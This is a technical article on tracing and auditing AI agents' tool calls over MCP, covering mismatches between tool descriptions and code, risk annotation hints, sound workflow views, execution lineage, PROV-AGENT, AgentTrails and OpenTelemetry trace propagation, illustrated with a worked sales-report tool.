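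Of the servers studied, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool, but the 183 with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server often share templates and writing habits, which would repeat the same mistake.

The most common type was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects of all three types made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools (2.8% of the usable pairs). Each case was counted once, under its main type, even when a tool had both a functional mismatch and a hidden effect, so probably more than 470 of the flagged tools have undeclared side effects.

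A tool description that overclaims can lead an auditor to believe in a step that never happened. According to its description, one real tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange shows a confirmation prompt that requires the user's approval, but its code submits the order directly. Someone reading a log of outer calls alongside that description would conclude that a person had approved every trade.

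Some classifications are debatable. Another tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the file to an outside service. The authors read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally. But "local" could refer only to where the file is stored, in which case the description is accurate and the fault is that it doesn't disclose the upload. The upload matters under either reading to someone converting a confidential contract.

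The authors advise developers to revise descriptions whenever they change the code, to claim only what they have implemented and to disclose side effects. For `report_sales`, this would take two sentences:

```
Returns total sales in US dollars for one region and one quarter,
excluding orders without a shipping date. Uploads the total and a
note on the exchange rate to the shared folder.
```

The extra text is worth including because it lets the model and the user know about the upload beforehand and adds only a few dozen tokens to each model call. The description is the same for every run, so it still wouldn't show that the tool excluded 80 orders on 5 October.

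### Correcting for the sample

In the 400 hand-labelled pairs, the checker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent ones, a recall of 97%. This overstates its recall in practice, because the sample contained 200 pairs that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, while flagged pairs were only 11% of the full set.

Each half of the sample can still be used to estimate the error rate in its own group. The 8 false positives mean that 96% of the flagged pairs were truly inconsistent. The 5 false negatives mean that 2.5% of the passed pairs were inconsistent too. Applying these rates to the full groups gives the last column:

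| Checker's verdict | Pairs in full set | Inconsistent in sample | Estimated inconsistent in full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,831 |
| Passed | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | 197 of 400 | 2,209 |

This estimate implies that about 2,200 tools, or 13% of the usable pairs, are inconsistent. The checker found 1,831 of them, a recall of 83%. A 2.5% error rate is only five tools in a sample of 200, but it amounts to hundreds across the 15,123 tools that passed.

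The calculation assumes that the authors drew at random within each group, as the paper reports. If they had favoured clear-cut pairs, for example, the true error rates would be higher. The estimate of missed tools also rests on only five cases. The 95% confidence interval for 5 in 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which corresponds to 120 to 870 missed tools and a recall of 94% to 68%.

The same correction does not work for the 35% figure for servers, because some of the missed tools are probably on servers already counted as affected, and the sample does not show how many.

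These error rates would suit a registry that screens tools before publishing them. Only about 4% of the checker's warnings would be false alarms, so developers would have reason to take its warnings seriously. But the checker would miss roughly one inconsistent tool in six, so a "verified" label would suggest more certainty than is justified.

### An earlier count of servers

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (February 2026) examined 10,240 MCP servers and measured how much of each server's code its documentation covered. The match was below 80% for 1,393 servers, or about 13%. The agreement with the earlier 13% figure is a coincidence.

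This figure counts servers, not tools. The documentation consisted of files such as the README, which developers write for people, whereas the model receives the tool descriptions. For example, one server's documentation omits functions for submitting and cancelling stock orders, but the model might still receive accurate descriptions of both. The method also deliberately ignores overclaiming, the most common type of inconsistency in the Fudan data. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on their 197 inconsistent pairs, it detected 90.

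Li and colleagues found that severe mismatches largely disappeared among the servers with the most GitHub stars, although some widely used servers still departed from their documentation. If the same holds for tool descriptions, the share of calls that go to inconsistent tools may be lower than the share of tools that are inconsistent.

### Questions the source code cannot answer

Both studies needed the source code, which outsiders can't get for many servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026. Of these, 49.7% were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% in mid-July. Some of the remote-only servers have public code, but a customer usually can't confirm that the company runs the published version. The Fudan results may not apply to closed-source servers. A company with paying customers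 might write more careful descriptions, or it might have more reason to collect data without mentioning it.

Static analysis also doesn't show what happens at run time. When an argument depends on the situation, such as an upload address read from a settings file, DCIChecker replaces it with a placeholder. The analytics event in a weather tool might be switched off everywhere, or it might send more data than the code suggests. Finding out requires a record made while the tool runs.

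A one-time check also goes out of date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions of 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of them had changed after 30 days. Each description covers a whole server rather than a single tool. Even a description that hasn't changed may no longer be accurate, because a developer can rewrite the code without updating the description.

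Nobody has compared composite tools with single-step tools, which is the largest gap in the evidence for choosing between a composite tool and a workflow graph. The Fudan study doesn't report inconsistency rates by number of inner steps. Composite tools plausibly have a higher rate, because they have more behaviour to describe and thus more to leave out. But the developer of a six-step tool might also take more care over its description than the developer of a one-line lookup. The figures on call depth don't show how many steps a tool performs, because a single function can query a database, delete rows and upload a file without calling any other function in the project.

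The study shows that tools' descriptions and code disagree often enough to matter. An operator who connects a hundred of these tools should expect about a dozen to behave differently from the descriptions given to the model.

### Hints about risk

A description is free text, which software cannot easily act on. MCP therefore lets developers attach annotations to a tool, including four true-or-false hints about its behaviour. A March blog post sets out the hints and their defaults (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last column of the table applies them to `report_sales`.

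| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `report_sales` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | false, because it uploads files |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | true if the upload replaces an earlier report |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | false if each call adds another copy |
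| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true | true if the exchange rate comes from a bank |

The defaults treat a tool without annotations as one that may make changes, including destructive ones, and reach outside systems. If a host application follows these defaults, a missing hint leads at most to an unnecessary question for the user, but a false hint can stop the application from asking a necessary one.

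Combining steps into one tool makes the hints coarser. If the company offered the six steps as separate tools, it could mark five as read-only and leave only `publish` unmarked. The composite tool has one set of hints, which must reflect its riskiest step. A host that asks for approval before running any tool not marked read-only would ask each time someone wanted a sales figure, and the user couldn't tell from the hint that the upload was the reason.

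The hints also don't cover what the tool changes, where it sends data or whether anyone can undo the result. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that booking a flight is a single operation for the caller but a workflow for the provider. If the connection fails partway, the caller may not know whether the booking went ahead, and no annotation offers a way to find out. Similarly, an assistant that loses its connection to `report_sales` can't tell from the hints whether the files reached the shared folder.

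### Whose hints to trust

The current Model Context Protocol specification, from July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the project's C# development kit, adds that clients should never rely on hints from an untrusted server when deciding how to use a tool.

When developers first proposed these flags, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling them all hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the March post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

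A server's annotations can be inaccurate even when its owner is trustworthy. The Fudan researchers stress that inconsistencies can arise without bad intent, for example when a developer adds a feature and forgets to update the description. A hint can go out of date in the same way.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar started 195 randomly chosen local servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. On each server, either all the tools had annotations or none did. Trofimov and Novikov queried remote servers in July 2026 and collected 98,291 tools, of which 74% had at least one hint. But one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools collected and filled in every hint on them. Of the remaining tools, 47% had no hints.

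Tools on popular servers can also lack annotations and security warnings. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers, chosen largely by GitHub stars. Only 325 of the tools had annotations. The descriptions seldom made up for this, as 65% gave only the tool's basic function and 7% mentioned security restrictions or warned against misuse.

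In the remote census, only 3.1% of tools declared a destructive operation. The share that were actually destructive could be higher, because Trofimov and Novikov read only the declarations, not the code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read code from 1,000 repositories in the official registry, looking for tools that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 70% of these tools had neither a destructive hint nor any confirmation step of their own, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%.

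A smaller group had hints that were wrong. Among the destructive tools that the authors' software flagged for closer study, about 5% had no confirmation step and had hints that marked them as read-only or non-destructive. The share rises to at least 10.6% when the destructive tools that the software missed are included. Some of these cases may be less serious than they sound, since human reviewers judged some of the "destructive" actions, such as renaming a project, to be reversible.

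Correct hints would rarely have helped so far. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source host applications and development kits handle an ordinary tool call under default settings. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference, because they either asked the user for approval anyway or never asked. The coding assistant Codex CLI was an exception and used the hints to decide whether to ask. VS Code, a code editor, ignored the destructive hint but skipped its usual approval request for tools marked read-only, so a false read-only hint would let a call run without approval.

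A group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering six proposals for changing the annotations, and whether servers should annotate a tool's results as well as its definition. An annotation on a result could show that a particular call uploaded two files, which a fixed description can't do, but it could still be deliberately false or mistaken, so clients would still have to trust the server.

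The project's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing instead of hints for firm guarantees. If the company ran `report_sales` in a sandbox that blocked access to the shared folder, the upload would fail on the first call, even if the description didn't mention it.

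## How wrapping changes the provenance of a result

A user who has read an accurate description of `report_sales` knows that it uploads a note about the exchange rate. To learn which data went into a particular note, the user needs that note's provenance. Wrapping the steps makes the provenance less detailed and can also make it wrong. The provenance record may link the note to data that had no effect on it, or omit a real link between two results.

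Long before language models called tools, scientific workflows had so many steps that the full provenance of a result was too long to read. Researchers looked for ways to group the steps without misleading the reader.

### User views

Biton, Cohen Boulakia and colleagues (2008) proposed user views to shorten answers to provenance questions. A user view groups the steps of a workflow into composite modules, and the grouping determines which steps and data the user sees. Their algorithm builds the grouping from a list of steps the user considers relevant.

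*Optimizing User Views for Workflows* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues, 2009) describes a biology workflow that splits database entries into sequences and annotations, aligns the sequences, curates the annotations, reformats the results and builds an evolutionary tree. A biologist who cares only about the alignment and the tree marks those two steps as relevant. The resulting view has four modules, and a query about the tree returns only data that passed between modules.

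A good view in their sense meets three conditions:

- Each module contains at most one relevant step, so the module can stand for that step.
- The view adds no dependency between relevant steps. This is soundness.
- The view removes no dependency between relevant steps. This is completeness.

In *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis* (2009), Sun, Liu and colleagues likewise call a view sound if it preserves the flow of data between tasks. They warn that an unsound view can lead to incorrect conclusions about provenance.

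A developer can check whether a single composite adds false dependencies by listing the steps that receive data from outside the composite and the steps that send data out. If every receiving step leads to every sending step, the composite adds none, because every input can affect every output.

### False dependencies in the sales report

Suppose a developer combines `drop_incomplete` and `fetch_rate` into one tool, `prepare_data`, because both prepare data for the conversion. The graph now has five nodes:

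```
fetch_orders     ->  prepare_data      (orders)
prepare_data     ->  convert_and_sum   (cleaned orders, rate)
prepare_data     ->  write_rate_note   (rate)
convert_and_sum  ->  publish           (total)
write_rate_note  ->  publish           (note)
```

The note doesn't depend on the orders, although it appears to, because the arrows lead back from the note through `prepare_data` to `fetch_orders`. Inside `prepare_data`, `drop_incomplete` receives the orders and `fetch_rate` outputs the rate, but no data passes between them, so the composite fails the check.

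If the company discovers that the order database contained duplicates on 5 October, it will want to withdraw everything that came from those orders. Because of the mistake in this graph, it would also withdraw a correct note. It might even restrict access to the note as confidential sales data, although the note contains only an exchange rate.

Wrapping all six steps causes a similar error. The note then appears to depend on the region, but a report on Asia for the same quarter would include the same note. The single record suggests four links between the two inputs and the two outputs, and only the one between the region and the note is false.

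The formal definition in Biton and colleagues would not detect this error, because it gives the whole workflow one input node and one output node. The input leads to the output, so the single call satisfies the definition. The false link appears only if the developer treats the region and the quarter as separate inputs, and the total and the note as separate outputs. The check for a composite tool therefore has to cover each argument and each result.

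Even the original six-node graph has a small version of the problem. `publish` receives the total and the note and uploads two files, so a reader who follows only the arrows would link each file to both inputs. The record for `publish` should pair each file with the input it came from.

### A sound grouping

The developer could instead combine `fetch_orders`, `drop_incomplete` and `convert_and_sum` into a tool named `total_sales`:

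```
fetch_rate       ->  total_sales       (rate)
fetch_rate       ->  write_rate_note   (rate)
total_sales      ->  publish           (total)
write_rate_note  ->  publish           (note)
```

Data enters `total_sales` at `fetch_orders`, which takes the region and the quarter, and at `convert_and_sum`, which takes the rate. Its only output is the total, and both entry points lead to it, so the composite is sound. The graph now has four nodes instead of six, and the note still depends only on the rate and the quarter.

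Merging `fetch_rate` with `write_rate_note` would reduce the graph to three nodes. This composite also passes the simple check, because the rate leads to the note, but the total would appear to come from a module that writes notes. The stricter definition in Biton and colleagues rules out this grouping if the reader has marked `write_rate_note` as relevant, because the composite then represents a step that the total never depended on. The three-node graph is acceptable for a reader who has no interest in the note.

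A view can't always be both faithful and short. Biton and colleagues calculated how many modules a good view may need in the worst case, where *k* is the number of relevant steps, counting the workflow's input and output as two of them:

```
series-parallel graphs:   2k - 3
graphs in general:        (2^(k-1) - k)^2 + k
```

A series-parallel graph is built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. If a reader marks four steps, *k* is 6 and the limits are 9 and 682 modules. Biton and colleagues think scientific workflows rarely fall outside the series-parallel class, but the sales graph does, because the exchange rate is used in both the note and a total that also depends on the orders. This isn't a problem with only six steps. In a workflow with thousands of steps, a few shared values like the rate could make a short, accurate summary impossible.

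A sound grouping can also hide what the reader most wants to know. `total_sales` shows every dependency correctly, but it contains `drop_incomplete`, so the reader still can't see that 80 orders are missing. With a user view, an accountant could mark `drop_incomplete` and `convert_and_sum` as relevant, and the rule of one relevant step per module would keep them in separate modules.

A user view is only a way of displaying a complete record, so an accountant and a security auditor can have different views of the same run. If a view turns out to be unsound, Sun and colleagues repair it by splitting the faulty composites with as few changes as possible. *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis* (Liu, Davidson and Chen, 2011) extends this work to constructing minimal sound views. A composite tool that keeps no record of its inner steps can't be split after a run, so its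 developer has to get the grouping right before the first run or save the inner record.

### Missing dependencies

Wrapping can also break the link between two calls. Suppose that on the day after the sales report, the assistant calls a tool named `board_summary`, which reads the newest files in the shared folder and writes a page for the company's directors. The log contains two lines:

```
2026-10-05 09:14:02  report_sales   region=Europe quarter=2026-Q3  result=101200      status=ok
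2026-10-06 08:30:11  board_summary  month=October                  result=summary_08  status=ok
```

The summary contains the $101,200, but the log doesn't show that the two calls are connected, because the figure passed through an upload that the first line omits. An accountant who later corrects the sales total would have no reason to correct the summary.

A missing dependency is usually worse than a false one, because it leaves an error in what the directors read, whereas a false one makes someone check a document that was fine. The problem is easy to fix here. If `report_sales` returned the identifiers of the files it uploaded, and `board_summary` returned those of the files it read, anyone could match them.

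### Values, versions and credit

The single record also omits the values passed between steps. The tool would return a total of $101,200 for 920 orders of €100 at a rate of 1.10, for 1,000 orders averaging €92 at the same rate, or for 1,000 orders of €100 at a rate of 1.012. An accountant with only the total can't tell whether orders are missing, a discount was applied or the exchange rate is wrong.

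A version number for the whole tool has a similar weakness. If the log shows version 2.3 in October and 2.4 in November, any of the six steps may have changed, so the reader has to doubt both the total and the note. If each step has its own version and the log shows that only `drop_incomplete` has changed, the reader has no reason to doubt the note.

Wrapping also makes credit and blame harder to assign. The W3C's PROV vocabulary can associate each activity with its own responsible party. In a record of all six steps, the bank could appear as the source of the exchange rate and the finance team as the author of the rule about shipping dates. A record of the single call has only one activity, which would naturally be associated with the company that runs the tool, though that company may have had nothing to do with the rate or the rule.

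The loss of the inner results is clearest in a rerun. Suppose the bank revises its third-quarter rate from 1.10 to 1.12 in November. If the inner results were saved, the company can keep the 920 orders from October and repeat only the steps that use the rate. The new total is 920 × €100 × 1.12 = $103,040, so the revision added $1,840.

With the composite tool, the company has to run everything again. By November, clerks have filled in the 80 missing shipping dates, so the tool returns 1,000 × €100 × 1.12 = $112,000. The total has risen by $10,800, but the record doesn't show that only $1,840 of the increase came from the new rate.

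### Execution lineage

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, describe a way to decide automatically which steps to rerun. They call it execution lineage. Each step *v* in a workflow graph gets an identity:

```
k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u : u is an immediate predecessor of v})
```

Here *h* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The symbol σ is the step's specification, and *x* is the fingerprint of its inputs. Because the formula includes the identities of the preceding steps, a change to any step also changes the identity of every step that depends on it. If a step's identity matches that of an earlier run, the system restores the saved result. Otherwise it runs the step.

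For the revised exchange rate, the system would do the following:

```
fetch_orders      same identity   restore 1,000 orders
drop_incomplete   same identity   restore 920 orders
fetch_rate        new identity    run again: 1.12
convert_and_sum   new identity    run again: $103,040
write_rate_note   new identity    run again
publish           new identity    run again
```

This works only if the bank's rate table counts as one of the inputs to `fetch_rate`. If the quarter is the only input, the quarter's fingerprint is the same in November as in October, and the system would restore the old rate of 1.10. Any step that reads outside data needs an input that marks the version of that data.

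Execution lineage can't track the steps inside a composite tool separately. Rosen and Rosen allow a node to contain several steps, such as selecting context, calling a model and validating the answer, but they treat them as one procedure. If `report_sales` were one node, the new rate would change its identity and all six steps would run again.

The paper tests the approach on a memo about whether a health system should expand remote medical appointments. One system keeps the memo and its supporting documents in a graph. The other two are ordinary agent loops, in which the model receives the old memo and the current source material and writes an update. In one of them, the model is also told what has changed. All three systems use GPT-5.2, and each ran three times per test.

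The first test adds new material about recruiting medical staff. The memo does not depend on this material, so it should stay the same. In the second, someone edits the criteria for the recommendation to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year and include controls on use. That edit should change the implementation plan and the memo but not the underlying evidence.

| Measure | Loop | Loop told of the change | Graph |
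|---|---|---|---|
| *Recruiting material added* | | | |
| Memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Recruiting material in the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| *Criteria edited* | | | |
| Memo reflects the new criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency between documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
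| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The recruiting result follows almost directly from the design. The graph system had a correct list of dependencies, which showed that the memo didn't use the recruiting material. The loops had no such list and had been asked for an update, so it isn't surprising that they wrote one. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that they are comparing whole systems with different information. The test shows the value of a correct graph but gives little evidence about how hard it is to make one.

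In the test with edited criteria, someone who read only the final memo would have judged all three systems successful. They differed in whether the memo agreed with the documents behind it. Rosen and Rosen also say the graph system preserved the earlier documents and passed the change on correctly, but they report no scores for the loops on these measures. With three runs per condition and one subject, the results show that the mechanism works, but not how much it would help elsewhere.

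Rosen and Rosen warn that mistakes in the graph can reduce the benefit, and unsound grouping is one such mistake. If `prepare_data` were a node, any change to the orders would give that node a new identity, so the system would write the note again even if the rate was the same. If a language model writes the note, its wording might then change for no reason.

### PROV-AGENT

Execution lineage requires someone to declare the dependencies before the run, whereas *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records them during the run. The model, developed at the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne, extends PROV with classes for AI agents. An `AIAgent` is a kind of PROV agent. Each tool execution is an `AgentTool` activity, and each language model call is an `AIModelInvocation` activity, which uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. If a tool relies on a model's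 answer, the record links the tool's activity to the model call that informed it. Ordinary computing tasks go into the same graph, so a reader can trace a result through both those tasks and the agent's steps.

The developer adds a decorator, a one-line label above a function, that makes the software save a tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. The developer also adds a wrapper around the language model that saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.

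The system is intended for a metal 3D printer that builds a part layer by layer. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings, and another program scores them. An agent then prompts GPT-4o to choose a setting based on the scores and its own earlier decisions. A bad choice in one layer can therefore affect all the later ones, and a print may have thousands of layers.

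Souza and colleagues show that the record can answer five kinds of question:

- What led to a given decision, all the way back to the sensor data?
- Which options did the agent have at layer 2, and what reasons did the model give?
- What were the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did a faulty value come from, and which results did it reach?

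They call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the real one. They did not measure how often the answers were complete or whether they helped engineers find errors faster.

The record shows which later decisions an error could have affected, but not which ones it changed. Each decision is an input to the next, so in a print with 1,000 layers, a query about a bad decision at layer 2 would return all 998 later decisions, even though some might have been the same without the error. Finding out which ones changed would require rerunning the later layers with a different decision at layer 2.

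PROV-AGENT can record some of the steps inside a composite tool. It records any model call that goes through the wrapper, but it records other steps only if the developer marks their functions with a second decorator. With just the tool decorator on `report_sales`, the record would contain the region, the quarter and the total, but not the dropped orders or the upload. Both decorators go in the tool's own code, so an operator who uses another company's tool can't add them.

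A provenance record can show false dependencies even when it includes the model calls. Suppose `report_sales` used one model call to choose which orders to exclude and another to write the note. PROV-AGENT would link both calls to the tool as a whole. A reader who traced the note back through the tool would reach both calls, even though the choice of orders had no effect on the note.

### AgentTrails

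Many operators have only ordinary logs from finished runs. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to recover the dependencies from these logs. The system needs no changes to the agent or its tools.

The system first turns every logged tool call into an activity and every output into an entity. It extracts identifying strings from each output, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers, and draws a link if one of them appears in the arguments of a later call. It then looks for weaker clues, such as a number or column name that occurs in both an earlier response and a later argument, and stores these as candidate links. Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, is consistent with the order of events and fits the graph's format. The three kinds of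 link stay distinguishable, so a reader can choose to trust only the exact matches.

If the six sales steps were separate tools, the method would recover some links more reliably than others. `fetch_orders` might return the identifier `orders_17`, which `drop_incomplete` then takes as an argument, an exact match. The exchange rate is harder to trace. `fetch_rate` returns 1.10 and `convert_and_sum` takes 1.10, but if another tool had returned a shipping fee of €1.10, the matching value would suggest a false dependency on that tool.

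In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues used the system on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the agent's calculations chronologically. The rebuilt graph showed that several independent quantities fed into one constant, which the agent then used in two separate energy calculations before combining them. In a second demonstration, they overlaid three runs of a genetics analysis and found that the two lower-scoring runs included calls that were absent from the best run.

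No one yet knows how often the rebuilt links are correct. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 true dependencies in ten logs by hand so that the rebuilt links can be compared with them. They describe the early results as promising but give no figures, and the full evaluation is under way.

AgentTrails can't show what happens inside a composite tool, because its smallest unit is the logged call. A run of `report_sales` that dropped 5 orders and one that dropped 80 would produce graphs of the same shape. But the method could recover the missing link to `board_summary` if both tools returned file identifiers, since a matching identifier is the kind of evidence it handles best. This would require a small extension, because Wu and colleagues look for the match in the later call's arguments, and `board_summary` would report the file in its result.

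### Influence and evidence

All of these systems trace how a result came about, which is separate from whether the result justifies what the agent then tells the user. In their survey of tracing in AI agents, Wang and colleagues call these two kinds of record execution provenance and evidence tracing. Execution provenance is a graph of the whole run, including its steps, data and the relations between them. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph that keeps the links showing which evidence supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim, or supplied its content, and omits the links that show only how the run unfolded.

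Neither the evidence for an answer nor its execution provenance can replace the other. Suppose the assistant first calls `report_sales` for Asia by mistake, then calls it for Europe and answers correctly. The evidence for the answer is the same as if it had called the tool just for Europe. Only the execution provenance shows the extra call, which may have caused an extra upload to the shared folder. A step can also influence an agent without being evidence for any claim. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false entry in an agent's memory, which can cause an action.

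Wrapping damages both kinds of record. The execution provenance loses the six inner steps. The only evidence for the claim "European sales were $101,200" is the number the tool returned, which matches the claim. With the inner record, a reader would know that the tool counted 920 of 1,000 orders and could judge that the evidence supports a narrower claim about orders with a shipping date.

Wang and colleagues also explain why more logging doesn't answer every question. Software can log which data a step used and generated, but an investigator has to infer whether the outcome depended on a particular input, for example by rerunning the step without it. A person or a model has to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They therefore advise developers to log each step rather than every token, and to put the rest of their effort into making reruns possible and developing a consistent method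 for judging support.

For a composite tool, this advice applies to the inner steps too. To find out whether the filter affected the October total, an accountant could give `convert_and_sum` all 1,000 of October's orders and compare the new total with the original. That requires the saved orders and a way to run that step separately. The survey's vocabulary could describe each inner step as a separate unit, but someone still has to record the steps.

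Even with a complete record, people may disagree about what the total depended on. Changing the price of one of the 80 dropped orders from €100 to €200 would leave the total at $101,200, but filling in its shipping date would raise it. One annotator might therefore link the dropped orders to the total, and another might not. Wang and colleagues note that a single run often has several defensible graphs. They suggest, among other things, scoring individual links instead of whole graphs and reporting how much the annotators agreed.

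The completeness of a record is also hard to measure, because the missing part was never recorded. The survey found no agreed definition for such a measure. It suggests running the task under software that records everything and using the full record as the standard. The company could do this for `report_sales` in an afternoon if it owned the code, but if a tool runs on someone else's server, only the server's owner could produce the full record.

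## Recording inner steps across the tool boundary

A server's owner can record the six inner steps of `report_sales` without splitting the tool. The model still makes one call with a region and a quarter, and the server reports each step as it runs.

The simplest method is to put the steps in the result. MCP results can hold structured data, so the server could return the total with a short list:

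```
total: 101200
steps:
  fetch_orders      1.2   orders out: 1000
  drop_incomplete   2.0   orders in: 1000, out: 920
  fetch_rate        1.1   dollars per euro: 1.10
  convert_and_sum   1.4   total: 101200
  write_rate_note   1.0   notes written: 1
  publish           3.1   files uploaded: 2
```

The model could then tell the user about the 80 missing orders. The list adds about a hundred tokens to each call. To avoid that, the server could put the list in the result's `_meta` field, which MCP provides for metadata. A host application can store this field without passing it to the model.

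However, the operator sees a list in the result only if the result arrives. If the connection fails during `publish`, the operator receives nothing, even though five steps have finished. A server that exports a span as each step ends would leave a record of those five.

### How a trace reaches the server

So that the server's spans can join its trace, the host application puts the trace's identifier in the `_meta` field of the request, under the key `traceparent`:

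```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "report_sales",
    "arguments": { "region": "Europe", "quarter": "2026-Q3" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines the format of this value, which has four parts separated by hyphens:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
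| Trace identifier | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole trace |
| Parent identifier | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The host's span for this call |
| Flags | `01` | The host is recording this trace (`00` if not) |

W3C's draft *Trace Context Level 3* suggests generating trace identifiers at random, partly so that traces from different companies don't get the same identifier and partly for privacy.

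The flag matters for auditing because busy applications often save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces. If the company kept 1 trace in 100, the run of 5 October would probably be missing. A trace meant for auditors has to cover every call, or at least every call to a tool with side effects.

Volkov and Eckel (2025) demonstrated the procedure in *The State of MCP Observability*. The client sends the identifiers of its current span with the tool call. The server extracts them, creates its own spans beneath the client's span and exports them to the monitoring service that the client uses, which joins the spans into one tree. The spans don't travel back through MCP, so the server's owner must be willing to send them somewhere the operator can read them.

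An agent had to summarize the top article on Hacker News, a news site, by calling a server that fetches web pages. When an outside party ran the server, the trace contained one span for the whole call. When the agent's developer ran it, the trace showed the web requests, which took about 350 milliseconds, and then the conversion of the page to text.

A full trace of `report_sales` would look like this:

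```
send tools/call report_sales               host
└─ handle tools/call report_sales          server
   ├─ fetch_orders      version=1.2  out=1000
   ├─ drop_incomplete   version=2.0  in=1000  out=920
   ├─ fetch_rate        version=1.1  rate=1.10
   ├─ convert_and_sum   version=1.4  total=101200
   ├─ write_rate_note   version=1.0
   └─ publish           version=3.1  files=2
```

The call has two spans because the host and the server each record it. Like the `caller` field on scripted tool calls, the tree doesn't show which step supplied each step's data unless the developer adds those six links separately.

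A change that Kludex (2026) submitted to MCP's Python development kit automatically creates the two outer spans and passes the identifiers between them, but it records nothing until a developer configures OpenTelemetry. The developer of `report_sales` would still have to create the six inner spans and attach the order counts.

### What SEP-414 requires

The MCP proposal SEP-414, *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (Cole, 2025), documents the use of `traceparent` in `_meta`, a practice that several development kits already followed. It covers three keys named in existing W3C standards: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for vendor-specific tracing information, and `baggage` for other values that should accompany the trace. Keys in `_meta` normally carry a prefix that identifies their owner, but SEP-414 exempts these three. Without this exemption, one developer might write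 `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and the trace would break between their programs.

The proposal is final and is listed among the minor changes in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. The release candidate announcement described a trace that starts in a host application, continues through the server and whatever the server calls, and appears as a single tree. The same release deprecated MCP's logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry for structured records.

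MCP makes this single tree possible but does not require it. Cole's rule applies only when a program passes trace identifiers through `_meta`, and the host's developer may choose not to send them. The proposal does not require the server to record its inner steps or share them, so the server's developer may ignore the identifiers, record one span for the whole call, or record all six steps and keep them private.

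Google Cloud's remote MCP servers, including the one for the BigQuery database, can, for example, generate one span for each tool call, with the call's status and duration, but no child spans. The server creates the span only if the flag in `traceparent` is `01` and the request passes authentication, authorization and other internal checks. If `report_sales` ran on such a server, the operator's trace would have two spans instead of eight, or only the host's own span if the server refused the call.

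When a provider does share its spans, monitoring software needs common names to interpret them. OpenTelemetry publishes these names as semantic conventions. Its conventions for MCP cover client and server spans, the passing of trace identifiers, and measurements such as call duration. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository along with its other conventions for generative AI (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, found that the repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August. The names may therefore change, so a company that wants to search its traces later should record which version it used.

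### Logs that reveal later changes

Even a trace with all six steps is produced by the server whose work it records. An auditor has to ask whether the trace was complete and accurate when the server wrote it, and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

A hash chain helps with later changes. It is a log in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, each entry has a sequence number *n*, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

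```
h_n = SHA-256( h_(n-1), n, contents of entry n )
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Suppose the server logs only the three steps that handle orders. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the chain would be:

```
n=1  previous=0000  fetch_orders     out=1000           hash=7c1e
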